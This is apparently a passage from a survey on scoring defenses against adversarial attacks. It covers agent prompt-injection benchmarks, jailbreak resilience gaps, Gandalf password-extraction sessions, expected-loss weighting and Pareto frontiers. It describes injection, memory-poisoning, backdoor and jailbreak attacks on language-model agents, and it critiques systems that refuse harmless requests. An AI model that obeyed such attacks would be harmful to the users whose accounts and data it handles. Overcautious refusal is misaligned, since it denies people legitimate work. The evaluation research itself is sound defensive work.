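Kairos leads by seven points on benign NRP but ranks third on attacked NRP, behind two defenses that only change the text the agent reads. Its utility under attack is low because later steps in a task often depend on an action that Kairos is still holding. Tasks kept 90% of their utility when they continued past one held action and 62% when they continued past two or more.

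Sandwiching has 19 points more utility under attack than Kairos, but its ASR is 29.5 points higher. Kairos is therefore the better defense for anyone who values a one-point reduction in ASR more than 0.64 points of utility under attack. Most people would do so for an agent that can spend money or delete files.

### Why CaMeL scores below no defense

Hempel and colleagues write that NRP weights attack success and utility equally. This is true of proportional changes, since raising either utility or resistance by 1% raises the score by 1%, but not of changes in percentage points. Because NRP is a product, a one-point change in resistance affects the score as much as a change of U/R points in utility, where U is utility and R is resistance.

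In adversarial training, the product usually gave a point of robustness more weight than a point of clean accuracy, but a strong defense for an agent can reverse this. With CaMeL, benign utility is 38.0% and resistance is 99.8%, so raising resistance by one point increases benign NRP only as much as raising utility by 0.38 points. For the undefended agent, the equivalent gain in utility is 1.56 points.

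Compared with no defense, CaMeL lowers benign utility by 44.7 points and ASR by 46.8 points. Subtracting ASR from benign utility puts CaMeL slightly ahead, 37.8 to 35.7, while benign NRP puts it behind, 37.9 to 43.8. Neither margin is enough to decide whether to use CaMeL. An assistant that summarizes public web pages might be better off without it, but an undefended agent with access to a bank account would obey the attacker in almost half of these cases.

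CaMeL's utility would probably be higher in practice, because the tests had no person to approve actions that a defense blocked.

A strict version of Kairos shows the same effect. It refuses every action its rules can't approve, instead of asking a second model. ASR stayed about the same, but benign utility fell to 42.7%. If ASR was still 2.7%, benign NRP was 41.5, again below the undefended agent's 43.8.

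### Doing the task and resisting the attack in the same run

Attacked NRP gives the chance that an agent both completes the user's task and resists the attack only if those two outcomes are independent. Benign NRP takes its two factors from different runs, so it can be read only as the chance that the agent completes one randomly chosen clean task and resists an attack in a separate, randomly chosen case.

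Three invented agents, each with 100 attacked runs, show how far attacked NRP can be from the share of runs in which the agent did the user's task and nothing for the attacker:

| What happened | Utility under attack | ASR | Attacked NRP | Task done and attack resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 runs: only the attacker's goal; 60 runs: only the user's task | 60% | 40% | 0.36 | 60% |
| 40 runs: both; 60 runs: only the user's task | 100% | 40% | 0.60 | 60% |
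| 50 runs: both; 50 runs: neither | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0% |

In the top row, the agent abandons the user's task whenever it obeys the attacker. The same 40 runs therefore lower both factors, and the product counts each failure twice. In the bottom row, the agent obeys the attacker every time it manages to do anything, so the product counts its incompetence as resistance.

MCP Security Bench can count one mistake twice. One of its attacks gives a malicious tool almost the same name as a genuine one. To decide whether the agent completed the user's task, the benchmark checks the logs for calls to the genuine tools the task needs. An agent that picks the malicious tool instead may therefore both fail the user's task and let the attack succeed.

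Hempel and colleagues say that an undefended agent that follows an injection often abandons the user's task. This fits their results for office work, where Kairos raised utility under attack from 27.9% to 60.0%. But in the banking tasks, the undefended GPT-4.1 agent had an ASR of 43.1% and a utility under attack of 83.3%. These add up to 126.4%, so the agent must have both followed the injection and completed the user's task in at least 26.4% of cases. In the Slack tasks, the figures were 88.6% and 60.0%, so it did both in at least 48.6%. In both groups, more than half of the successful attacks left the user's task complete, so a user who checked only whether the task was done would not have noticed them.

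The published figures also limit how wrong the product can be. Write $J$ for the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the task and resists the attack. Then

$$\max(0,\ U_a-\text{ASR}) \;\le\; J \;\le\; \min(U_a,\ 1-\text{ASR})$$

Applying this to each of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks and averaging the results puts the undefended agent's $J$ between 21.7% and 41.0%, compared with an attacked NRP of 31.7. With Kairos, $J$ is between 66.8% and 69.5%, compared with an attacked NRP of 67.6. The assumption of independence therefore matters a lot for weak defenses but hardly at all for a defense that stops nearly every attack.

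Researchers don't need this assumption, because they can count $J$ from their logs. *DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) similarly scores each run as a whole, and a run passes only if it meets every condition. An agent that correctly refuses an unauthorized refund but reveals a customer's data gets zero for that run, whereas averaging the two results would give it half credit. But a failed run could mean either a leak or a less serious lapse, so the pass rate needs a breakdown of the failures beside it.

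### Weak agents and vulnerable agents can tie

A low ASR may only mean that a model is bad at using tools, since the attacker's goal usually requires them too. Among the 13 models in Agent Security Bench, Mixtral-8x7B had the lowest ASR, 19.01%, but it completed none of the user tasks. Its NRP is therefore zero, which is clearly more sensible than ranking it first on ASR alone.

The product is less helpful for agents that are weak but not useless. These results come from MCP Security Bench, which tested ten models with 12 kinds of attack:

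| Model | Utility under attack | ASR | Attacked NRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1 70B | 37.49% | 23.37% | 28.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.96% | 58.56% | 29.82 |
| Llama3.1 8B | 34.10% | 19.74% | 27.37 |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.15% | 47.23% | 26.99 |

GPT-4o-mini completes almost twice as many tasks as Llama3.1 70B and follows the attacker's instructions two and a half times as often, yet their Net Resilient Performance scores are about one point apart. The two models are not interchangeable, either for a company that needs a reliable assistant for harmless work or for one that handles medical records. A minimum utility requirement, like the one in SaTML's language-model contest, would at least exclude the agents that complete only a third of their tasks.

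Defenses can also tie. AutoDojo, a version of AgentDojo in which the attacker rewrites each injection to get past the defense, gives an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent a benign utility of 66.7% and an ASR of 52.4%. Spotlighting lowers these to 59.6% and 46.8%. Both have a benign NRP of 31.7, so the score doesn't show whether spotlighting was worth using. Kairos has a higher benign NRP than Progent, 59.6 compared with 58.3, although Progent has the lower ASR, 7.7% compared with 8.8%. The difference in ASR is about four of the 389 attacked cases, and neither lead means much.

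Zhang, Li and colleagues recommend NRP for comparing two models when one is both more useful and more vulnerable. In their example, Llama3.3 70B has a utility under attack of 60.98% and an ASR of 46.61%. GPT-4o-mini's utility is 10.98 points higher and its ASR is 11.95 points higher. The Llama model has the higher NRP, at 32.55 against 29.82. The Llama model is better if preventing a point of ASR is worth more than 0.92 points of utility.

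NRP can also fall when security improves. MCIP, a defense that classifies risky interactions between agents and tools, lowered ASR for all ten models, but NRP fell for three of them. For GPT-5, ASR fell from 37.17% to 33.35% and utility under attack fell from 84.33% to 70.11%, so NRP fell from 52.99 to 46.73. The score is useful here because ASR alone would show only the improvement in security.

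### Averages of NRP

Both benchmarks calculate average NRP across models by multiplying average utility by one minus average ASR, instead of averaging the models' NRP scores. For Agent Security Bench, this gives 15.64, while the average of the 13 scores is 12.48. The first figure is higher because the more capable models tended to be easier to attack, which is hidden when utility and ASR are averaged separately. In MCP Security Bench, the method makes MCIP's average effect look smaller, a gain of 1.18 points instead of 1.81.

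Which model has the higher NRP also depends on which attacks are included. Zhang, Huang and colleagues average ASR equally over five categories, including prompt injection, poisoning of the agent's memory and a backdoor planted in its instructions. With that average, LLaMA3-70B has an NRP of 30.03 and GPT-4o has 28.12. Against memory poisoning alone, GPT-4o would score 71.1 and LLaMA3-70B 65.3. Against the backdoor alone, GPT-4o would score zero, because the attack worked every time, and LLaMA3-70B would score 28.6. A company whose agents have no long-term memory could leave memory poisoning out of the average.

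### The Resilience Gap in jailbreak tests

Some tests measure how much an attack changes a system instead of multiplying two results. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, do this for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model give answers that it would normally refuse. Here the attacker is the user, and the test involves no tools. Each system receives a set of hazardous requests, first as written and then disguised by known jailbreak techniques. The Resilience Gap is

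$$\text{Resilience Gap} = \text{safe-response rate without attack} - \text{safe-response rate under attack}$$

The subtraction resembles the correction of a backdoor's ASR by a clean model's, and it answers a similar question: how much of the harm did the attack cause? It doesn't tell a reader how safe the system is. Four invented systems make the difference clear:

| System | Safe without attack | Safe under attack | Resilience Gap |
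|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 99% | 90% | 9 points |
| Careless | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| Answers every hazardous request | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

Careless has a smaller gap than Careful but gives unsafe answers four and a half times as often under attack. The last two systems have the best gap in the table, but neither is fit to deploy. Maple and colleagues warn that a system with weaker safety at the start may lose less under attack, and they call a system that does nothing "vacuously safe". They advise reading safety and resilience results together with measures of capability, which would reveal a system that refuses everything.

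The benchmark therefore reports each system's safe-response rates before and after the attacks, the gap between them, and an overall grade. The two rates are enough to distinguish Careful from Careless.

Across eight systems, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, an average gap of 7.57 points, but hardly any of the systems had a gap close to that average. The three smaller systems had a mean gap of about 21 points. If the average weights every system equally, the five larger ones must have had a mean gap of about zero. Three of those five had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack.

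A negative gap could mean that a system is robust, but Maple and colleagues list several other explanations. The system may have failed to understand the disguised request, the automated graders may have made mistakes, or the system may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. In the last case, it would also refuse harmless requests in the same style, such as a novelist asking it to play a villain. The refusals would look like resilience in the gap, and only a separate test of utility would show that the system refuses harmless requests.

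The starting rate of 11.08% also depends on how the researchers chose the 264 requests. They kept only requests that had drawn an unsafe answer from at least two of 12 systems in an earlier screening, then favored those that most of the systems handled safely. This makes sense for a jailbreak test, because a request that no system ever answers is of little use, and one that every system already answers needs no jailbreak. But a different selection would have changed the starting rates and therefore the gaps, even with the same systems and attacks.

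Maple and colleagues publish results for each kind of hazard, such as violent crime or privacy, only as totals across all the systems. They withhold each system's results by hazard because each hazard has just 24 original requests and the automated graders still make too many errors to support a margin of error. Readers can see how far a system's overall safety fell under attack, but not whether the fall came from advice on weapons or from copyright violations.

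## Weighting by attack frequency and cost of error

A defender who can install only one model has to rank the candidates, and comparing attack success and clean accuracy separately may not settle the order. The composite scores above do settle it, but the form of each formula determines how much one measure counts against the other. Expected loss sets those weights from how often attackers strike in the application and how much each kind of error costs. This is the strongest case for a single score because the result has a plain meaning, such as errors per thousand inputs, and anyone who objects to the weights can say which input to them is wrong.

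### Expected accuracy

Let $p$ be the share of inputs that attackers have altered. A model with clean accuracy $A$ and robust accuracy $R$, both measured over all test inputs, then gets this share of its answers right:

$$\text{expected accuracy} = (1-p)A + pR$$

This is the weighted mean with $w = 1-p$, so its exchange rate is $p/(1-p)$. The equal weights of W-Robust correspond to attacks on half of all inputs. The harmonic mean usually corresponds to a higher attack frequency. For the adversarially trained MobileNet-v2, with 83.87% clean and 43.43% robust accuracy, the harmonic mean's exchange rate is 3.7, which corresponds to attacks on 79% of inputs.

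In a passage of his own in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Ian Goodfellow argues that researchers should set the trade-off to match actual conditions of use. He writes that in most cases it is too optimistic to assume that an attacker is never present and too pessimistic to assume that one always is.

Zhao and Stamm use the same formula for their road-sign defenses and set $p$ to 0.5 throughout. Their undefended classifier, which misread every stickered sign but no clean ones, scores 0.50. A median filter, which smooths the image, scores 0.52. With it, the classifier read 38% of the stickered signs correctly but misread a third of the clean ones. The filter lowers expected accuracy unless at least 47% of signs have stickers. If 1% do, expected accuracy falls from 99% to 66%.

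The break-even share for any two models follows from setting their expected accuracies equal. If the second model has $\Delta A$ less clean accuracy and $\Delta R$ more robust accuracy than the first, then

$$p^* = \frac{\Delta A}{\Delta A + \Delta R}$$

With ordinary training, MobileNet-v2 has 93.35% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 9.48 points and raises robust accuracy by 43.43 points. The two models make the same number of mistakes when about 18% of inputs are attacked (9.48/52.91). Below that share, the ordinary model makes fewer mistakes overall, even though every attack on it succeeds.

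### Adding the cost of errors

The calculation so far treats all mistakes as equally bad. With a face-recognition lock, turning away the owner wastes a few seconds, while letting in a thief could cost far more. Write $c_n$ for the cost of an error on an ordinary input and $c_a$ for the cost of an error on an attacked one. The expected loss per input is

$$(1-p)(1-A)\,c_n + p(1-R)\,c_a$$

If $k = c_a/c_n$, the break-even share becomes

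$$p^* = \frac{\Delta A}{\Delta A + k\,\Delta R}$$

For the two MobileNet models, this gives:

| Cost of an attacked error, relative to an ordinary one | Break-even share of attacked inputs |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 69% |
| Equal | 18% |
| 10 times | 2.1% |
| 100 times | 0.2% |
| 1,000 times | 0.02% |

The exchange rate is now $kp/(1-p)$. Equal weights could therefore also fit a system where attackers alter 1% of inputs and each successful attack does 99 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. That would be a good reason to use the plain mean, but a paper that relies on it should state those numbers.

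Robust training also costs more. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) includes this extra cost, $D$, and derives how much each error must cost before a robust model is worth building. If all errors cost the same, the threshold is $D/(Ap - z)$, where $z$ is the robust model's loss in accuracy. This formula holds if the ordinary model fails on every attacked input and the robust model is as accurate under attack as without one.

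The second assumption favors the robust model. Suppose robust training costs an extra \$5,000, the model will process a million inputs, and attackers alter 20% of them. Under the formula's assumptions, the robust MobileNet prevents about 92,000 errors, so it pays for itself if each error costs more than 5 cents. With its measured robust accuracy of 43.43%, it prevents only about 11,000 errors, so each would have to cost more than 45 cents.

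### When attackers respond to the defense

Expected loss treats $p$ as fixed, even though attackers choose whether to attack and a defense changes what they can gain. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle et al., 2021) models this as a game. The defender chooses between an ordinary and a robust model, and the attacker chooses whether to attack, with neither knowing the other's choice. The attacker controls at most a share $r_{\max}$ of the inputs.

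The defender earns a reward for each correct answer, pays a penalty for each wrong one and pays to run the model. If both models cost the same to run, the defender simply wants the highest expected accuracy. The attacker pays $o$ to alter an input, gains $g$ if the attack succeeds and loses $l$ if it fails. An attack is therefore worthwhile when

$$\text{ASR} > \mu = \frac{o+l}{g+l}$$

For example, if altering an image costs the attacker one cent, a successful attack earns a dollar, and a failed one carries no penalty, attacking is profitable whenever more than 1% of attempts succeed.

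Attacks succeed 100% of the time against the ordinary MobileNet and 56.57% of the time against the robust one. If $\mu$ is below 56.57%, attacking is worthwhile against both models, so the robust model reduces the damage but doesn't deter the attacker. The attacker alters every input within reach whichever model the defender picks, so $p$ equals $r_{\max}$ and the break-even calculation still holds.

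If $\mu$ is between 56.57% and 100%, attacking pays only against the ordinary model, and the objection has real force. Suppose $\mu$ is 70% and $r_{\max}$ is above 18%. If the defender always uses the robust model, attackers stay away, which makes the ordinary model the better choice. If the defender switches, attackers return. The only stable outcome is a mixed strategy, in which each side chooses at random with fixed probabilities. With subscript 1 for the ordinary model and 2 for the robust one, the defender uses the ordinary model with probability

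$$s = \frac{R_2 - 1 + \mu}{R_2 - R_1}$$

which is 31% here. That makes attacks succeed exactly 70% of the time, so the attacker gains nothing by attacking more or less. The attacker alters 18% of inputs, the share at which the defender's two models are equally good.

In this second case, a defender can't safely use the attack rate seen with one model to judge another. A company that installed the robust model and then saw almost no attacks might switch to the ordinary one, expecting it to do better, and bring the attackers back. It should compare each model at the attack rate that model would attract. If attackers can see which model is in use and the robust one deters them completely, the robust model scores 83.87% and the ordinary one scores $93.35\% \times (1 - r_{\max})$. The robust model is then better once $r_{\max}$ exceeds about 10%, instead of 18%.

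Samsinger and colleagues think the first case is more realistic, because attacks are cheap and attackers rarely face punishment. They also consider the mixed outcome too unstable to matter much in practice, since a small change by either side leads the other to abandon it. This makes $r_{\max}$ the most important number, and they advise against defending a classifier when $r_{\max}$ is at or below the break-even share. From published CIFAR-10 results, they put that share at about 17% for one well-known adversarially trained network and about 10% for models from a later method. They suggest that $r_{\max}$ may be as low as 1% in practice, which would favor the ordinary model in both cases.

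That advice depends on their assumption that all errors cost the same, which they acknowledge is a simplification. For the MobileNet models with $r_{\max}$ at 1%, the ordinary model is better only if an attacked error costs less than about 22 times as much as an ordinary one. Many security systems exist because a successful attack costs more than that. When attacks cost little, the game answers the objection about attackers' behavior, but it doesn't determine $r_{\max}$, which Samsinger and colleagues note neither side knows in practice.

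### When accuracy depends on the attack rate

The formula also assumes that $A$ and $R$ stay the same as $p$ changes, which may be false for a defense that monitors incoming queries. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) presents such a defense against attackers who see only a model's answers and must send it thousands of slightly different images. The defense stores queries it has flagged as suspicious. When a new query closely resembles the latest of these, the defense misleads the attacker by returning the second most likely label instead of the first.

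The defense was trained in a simulation where each query had a 50% chance of coming from an attacker, then tested without retraining on traffic that contained no attacks. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 0.4 to 1.1 points lower on the attack-free traffic than in the 50% test, across eight combinations of model, attack and training setup. In the worst case, it fell from 91.59% to 90.48%, while the same model without the defense had 91.69%. A defender who used the figure from the 50% test would therefore estimate that the defense lowers accuracy for ordinary users by 0.1 points, when it actually lowers it by 1.2.

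Tsingenopoulos and colleagues say that a defender can retrain the defense if the attack rate changes. That is true in principle, but the defender first has to notice the change, and the defense itself doesn't identify which queries come from attackers.

It also matters whether $p$ counts queries or attacks. In these tests, one attack could use up to 5,000 queries to produce a single harmful image. At that maximum, one attack for every 5,000 ordinary queries would make attack queries half of all traffic. If only the final image causes damage, using $p = 0.5$ in the expected-loss formula would greatly overstate the harm.

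### Gandalf the Red

Sessions are a more natural unit for chatbots, where an attacker can keep trying. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, propose a weighted score for language-model applications as part of D-SEC, the Dynamic Security Utility Threat Model. It measures attackers and legitimate users separately:

$$V = (1-\lambda)\cdot\text{security} + \lambda\cdot\text{utility}$$

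Security is usually the attacker failure rate, the share of attackers who never succeed during a session. Utility is usually the session completion rate, the share of users' sessions in which the defense blocks nothing. The weight $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1, and a higher value favors utility.

The attacks come from Gandalf, an online game in which players try to make a chatbot reveal a password. The researchers collected 279,675 prompts over about five weeks in 2024, assigning players at random to different language models and tasks. With GPT-4 as a general chatbot and a filter for forbidden words, 57% of players got the password, and those who did needed 16.4 prompts on average. Counting individual prompts instead of sessions would make this defense look much stronger.

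Pfister and colleagues then combined the word filter, a second language model that checks the conversation, and a strict set of instructions for the chatbot. They resubmitted players' final prompts to each defense, leaving out those that a weaker set of instructions had already stopped. To measure utility, they wrote 60 harmless prompts that resemble attacks, such as a request to encode "BINGO" in base64. They compared blocking a prompt if any defense flags it, blocking it only if all three do, and using the best of the 256 possible rules for combining three yes-or-no decisions.

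| $\lambda$ | Any defense flags it | All three flag it | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The top and bottom rows give each rule's security and utility. In those two rows, the best rule is to block everything or to block nothing. At 0.25, blocking whatever any defense flags is as good as any other rule, and at 0.5 and 0.75, a rule between the two simple ones is best.

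The two simple rules tie when $\lambda$ is about 0.66. Pfister and colleagues leave the choice of $\lambda$ to the developer, who can calculate it from attack frequency and the costs of the two errors, as before. If attackers start 1% of sessions, the stricter rule is better when a successful attack costs more than about 51 times as much as blocking a legitimate user.

The weight at which the two rules tie also depends on which users the developer has in mind. In the game's hardest level, which used all three kinds of defense, the chatbots blocked about a third of the tricky harmless prompts but only about 5% of ordinary ones. If the stricter rule had a utility of 95% instead of 62%, it would stay ahead until $\lambda$ was at least 0.93. Changing the test prompts can therefore affect the comparison as much as a large change in the weight.

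The weight can also help choose how strict a defense should be. Pfister and colleagues tested a defense that ends a session after a set number of flagged prompts. A lower limit stops more attackers but also ends more legitimate conversations. For the combined defense and the tricky harmless prompts, the best limit at $\lambda = 0.4$ was two flagged prompts.

No choice of $\lambda$ can account for harm that the utility term misses. With the strict instructions, GPT-4 refused only 0.2% of ordinary prompts, so its session completion rate was almost perfect, but its answers were typically about 15% shorter than without a defense. Pfister and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that a defense can reduce quality without blocking anything, although shorter answers aren't always worse.

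### Reporting a range of weights

A defender rarely knows $p$ or $k$ precisely, but a rough estimate may be enough. What matters is whether the plausible range of exchange rates, $kp/(1-p)$, includes the rate at which two models tie. The ordinary and adversarially trained MobileNets tie at 0.22. B-MTARD and RSLAD, the two adversarial training methods that swapped places under the mean and the harmonic mean, tie at 1.19. Three invented applications show how this works:

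| Application | Attacked share | Cost ratio $k$ | Exchange rate | Ordinary or adversarially trained | B-MTARD or RSLAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting family photos | 0.1–1% | 1–10 | 0.001–0.10 | Ordinary | B-MTARD |
| Filtering banned images | 40–60% | 0.5–2 | 0.33–3.0 | Adversarially trained | Undecided |
| Face-recognition lock | 0.01–1% | 100–10,000 | 0.01–101 | Undecided | Undecided |

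For the family photos, the choice is clear even though the estimates of attack frequency and cost of error each span a factor of ten. For the lock, better estimates are worth getting before choosing a model. The image filter's owner can choose adversarial training with the current estimates, but would need to know more to choose between the two methods.

Estimates of $p$ are most reliable where someone eventually learns which inputs were attacks, as when a bank's customers report fraud. Logs of detected attacks are less reliable because they omit attacks that succeeded without anyone noticing. They may also reflect the deterrent effect of the current defense. A new product may have no data, in which case a range covering several powers of ten reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure.

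Researchers who publish a defense usually don't know who will use it, so they can't choose the weights. They can print both accuracies and state the range of attack rates over which each method is best. Samsinger and colleagues do this for a method with an adjustable setting, $m$. At equal error costs, the undefended model is best when attackers alter less than about 10% of inputs, $m = 2$ is best from there to about 30%, and $m = 8$ is best above that. Two other settings, 4 and 10, are never best. Readers with different costs can convert each limit by dividing its odds, $p/(1-p)$, by $k$. If an attacked error costs ten times as much as an ordinary one ($k = 10$), the 10% limit becomes about 1.1% and the 30% limit about 4.1%.

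## Pareto frontiers and separate reporting

Calculating expected loss requires both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, ideally at several settings of each defense. Readers who can't estimate the attack rate can use the same figures to find the Pareto frontier, the settings that no other setting dominates. The frontier shows how much clean accuracy is lost with each gain in resistance, though it doesn't identify a single best setting.

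### Printing both numbers

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give a checklist for papers on defenses against evasion attacks. Reporting clean accuracy is one of the items where a mistake can invalidate a paper's claims. They note that any loss of clean accuracy may be too much if attacks are rare and do little harm.

The clean accuracy of a defense that rejects suspicious inputs depends on the rejection threshold, so a single figure isn't enough. Carlini and colleagues suggest reporting a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the results at every threshold. The table gives three points for an invented detector. The detector protects a model with 92% clean accuracy from an attack that succeeds unless the input is rejected. We count rejected clean images as errors and assume they are no harder to classify than the rest.

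| Clean inputs rejected | Attacked inputs rejected | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 91.1% | 40% |
| 5% | 85% | 87.4% | 15% |
| 20% | 97% | 73.6% | 3% |

A paper that chose the threshold by Defense Effectiveness Rating would report only the middle row, but a photo app might be better off with the top row and a bank with the bottom one. Carlini and colleagues add that some systems are allowed to reject attacked images but must still classify merely noisy ones, so a test of such a system should count rejections of noisy images separately.

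RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defenses against evasion attacks, lists both clean and robust accuracy but ranks models by robust accuracy. A model with 0.1 points more robust accuracy therefore ranks higher even if its clean accuracy is 10 points lower. That order is a poor guide for most applications, but readers can use the two columns to rank the models by their own criteria. Each entry is a single operating point, so readers can't see how a defense would perform at another setting.

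### Building a frontier

A frontier shows the results of a defense at many settings. Researchers can build one in six steps:

1. Choose a range of settings, from the defense being off to a strength that clearly ruins the model.
2. Attack the model at every setting, adapting the attack each time. Carlini and colleagues warn that existing attacks with default settings may fail against a new defense for reasons that a real attacker could fix.
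3. Measure clean accuracy and resistance at each setting and plot the pairs.
4. Remove every setting that another one dominates.
5. Add error bars for both measurements.
6. Choose a setting on one set of inputs and report its results on another.

Zimmer and colleagues swept the strength of the defense that adds random noise to images. They tested it with PopSkipJump, an attack designed for models whose answers vary at random. These are three of the results on CIFAR-10, where the undefended model has 95% clean accuracy:

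| Noise level | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 94% | 53% |
| 0.05 | 82% | 71% |
| 0.07 | 65% | 60% |

The sweep shows that noise of 0.07, the earlier example of a defense that lowers clean accuracy, is probably a bad choice for everyone, because less noise gave both higher clean accuracy and lower attack success. Without the other noise levels for comparison, it looked like a trade-off that might suit some applications.

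The clean accuracies come from 10,000 images, so the 17-point gap between the two stronger noise levels is far larger than sampling error. The robust accuracies come from only 100 images, so chance could explain some of the 11-point gap between those levels.

Zimmer and colleagues then proposed adding noise only when the model's confidence is below a threshold. The model classifies most ordinary images with high confidence, but attackers who see only its answers have to search near the boundary between two classes, where confidence is low. With a noise level of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.8, clean accuracy was 94% and robust accuracy was 59%.

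They compare this with constant noise of 0.07 and report a gain of 29 points in clean accuracy for a loss of 1 point in robust accuracy. But constant noise of 0.07 is a dominated setting. Constant noise of 0.02 already had 94% clean accuracy and 53% robust accuracy, so the gain over it is 6 points in robust accuracy and none in clean accuracy. Their best setting at 94% clean accuracy has 62% robust accuracy, a gain of 9 points over the same baseline.

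The new method may also have benefited from chance because it was tested at more settings. Zimmer and colleagues tested constant noise at six levels and selective noise at 66 combinations of level and threshold, which include constant noise as a special case. If every setting had a true robust accuracy of 50%, the best of six independent tests on 100 images would average about 56%, and the best of 66 would average about 62%.

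Their results for another defense, which compresses each image as a JPEG file, vary too much for sampling error to be the only cause. Against the SurFree attack on CIFAR-100, at one compression level, thresholds of 0.8, 0.9, 0.97, 0.99 and 1 gave robust accuracies of 51%, 94%, 85%, 49% and 85%, while clean accuracy stayed at 56% or 57%. The attack probably got stuck at some settings. A frontier keeps the highest robust accuracies, so it tends to include the settings where the attack happened to fail.

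Zimmer and colleagues report gains of up to 34 points against SurFree, but part of these gains may come from these failures. A safer test would run several attacks on each image and count the image as robust only if none of the attacks succeeded.

In *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) split the usual test data, using 40% to choose settings and the other 60% (6,000 images on CIFAR-10) to measure the chosen ones. This reduces the effect of choosing settings that score well by chance.

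### Mixing two models as a baseline

Raising constant noise from 0.02 to 0.05 lowers clean accuracy by 12 points and raises robust accuracy by 18 points, which is a move along the frontier. A new method improves the frontier only if it achieves combinations of clean and robust accuracy that existing methods can't.

Existing methods can reach more pairs than the ones in their tables, because a company can mix two models. It could assign each user at random to one of them and keep that assignment. If a share $q$ of users gets the second model, the averages over all users are

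$$A = (1-q)A_1 + qA_2, \qquad R = (1-q)R_1 + qR_2$$

An even mix of noise levels 0.02 and 0.05 has 88% clean accuracy and 62% robust accuracy. By varying $q$, the company can reach any point on the straight line between the two settings. A new method should do better than that line, since mixing the two settings takes no new research.

The company could also choose a model at random for each input. Against the strongest possible attacks, robust accuracy would be at least as high as the formula gives, because one image would have to fool both models to succeed every time. But this holds only if the attacker gets one try. An attacker who can resubmit an image needs to fool only one model and can keep trying until the system picks that model.

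Selective noise passes this test at some settings but not at others. At a noise level of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.97, it has 87% clean accuracy and 64% robust accuracy. Mixing the two constant noise levels to get the same clean accuracy gives 63.5% robust accuracy, so selective noise is no real improvement there. The 9-point gain at 94% clean accuracy is more promising, though its standard error is about 7 points if the tests used different images.

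Whether a method improves the frontier also depends on which methods it is compared with. Zimmer and colleagues also tried their approach with random cropping. At 91% clean accuracy, it raised robust accuracy against PopSkipJump from 37% to 43%, but an adversarially trained model reached 83%. Selective cropping therefore improves the frontier only for someone who can't retrain the model.

### Comparing defenses at a fixed loss of accuracy

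A paper that compares defenses at one limit on lost clean accuracy uses only one point from each frontier, so the result can depend heavily on the limit. The table gives the highest robust accuracy within each of four limits, using the noise settings that Zimmer and colleagues report for CIFAR-10.

| Largest loss of clean accuracy | Constant noise | Mix of two constant levels | Selective noise |
|---|---|---|---|
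| 1 point | 53% | 53% | 62% |
| 8 points | 53% | 63.5% | 64% |
| 12 points | 53% | 69.5% | 71% |
| 13 points | 71% | 71% | 71% |

Selective noise's lead over constant noise grows from 9 points to 18, then disappears when the limit rises by one more point. The lead looks so large at the 12-point limit because no reported constant level has a clean accuracy between 82% and 94%. Mixing the constant levels fills this gap and reduces the lead to 1.5 points. Selective levels can also be mixed, which would raise robust accuracy at the 8-point limit to about 68%, so selective noise keeps some advantage there.

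An author who reports only one limit should explain why it suits the application. Readers who prefer another limit need the clean accuracies, not just a statement that the loss was small. Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) write in *Universal Backdoor Attacks* that their backdoored models are as accurate as publicly available counterparts. But their main table for ImageNet contains only attack success rates (ASRs), and the analysis of clean accuracy is in an appendix, which matters as much as the table for an attacker who can accept only a tiny loss.

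### Settings that a weighted sum can't select

A weighted sum of the two measurements can never select some settings on the frontier, whatever the weights. The made-up defenses Light and Heavy can show this, with a third one between them:

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 94% | 40% |
| Medium | 88% | 43% |
| Heavy | 80% | 50% |

None of the three dominates another. Medium's clean accuracy is 6 points lower than Light's and its robust accuracy is 3 points higher, so it beats Light only if a point of robust accuracy is worth more than 2 points of clean accuracy. It beats Heavy only if a point of robust accuracy is worth less than 8/7 (about 1.14) points of clean accuracy. Medium therefore can't beat both at any fixed exchange rate.

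On a plot, Medium lies below the straight line from Light to Heavy, in a dent in the frontier. A weighted sum gives the same score to all points on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. As this line moves outward toward higher scores, it last touches the frontier at Light or Heavy, so a weighted sum never gives Medium the highest score.

Medium is still the best choice for someone who needs at least 85% clean accuracy and can install only one model. If mixing models is acceptable, a mix of Light and Heavy with 88% clean accuracy and 44.3% robust accuracy beats Medium.

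Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov offer both a frontier and a weighted sum for choosing how to train a model. They search ordinary training settings, such as the learning rate, for ones that make backdoors harder to plant. To test a setting, they poison some of the training data with a backdoor that is very easy to learn, with a trigger covering 5% of each input. Some search programs can look for a frontier directly. For programs that accept only one objective, they propose maximizing

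$$\alpha A - (1-\alpha)\,\text{ASR}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\Delta_{\text{ASR}}}{\Delta_A + \Delta_{\text{ASR}}}$$

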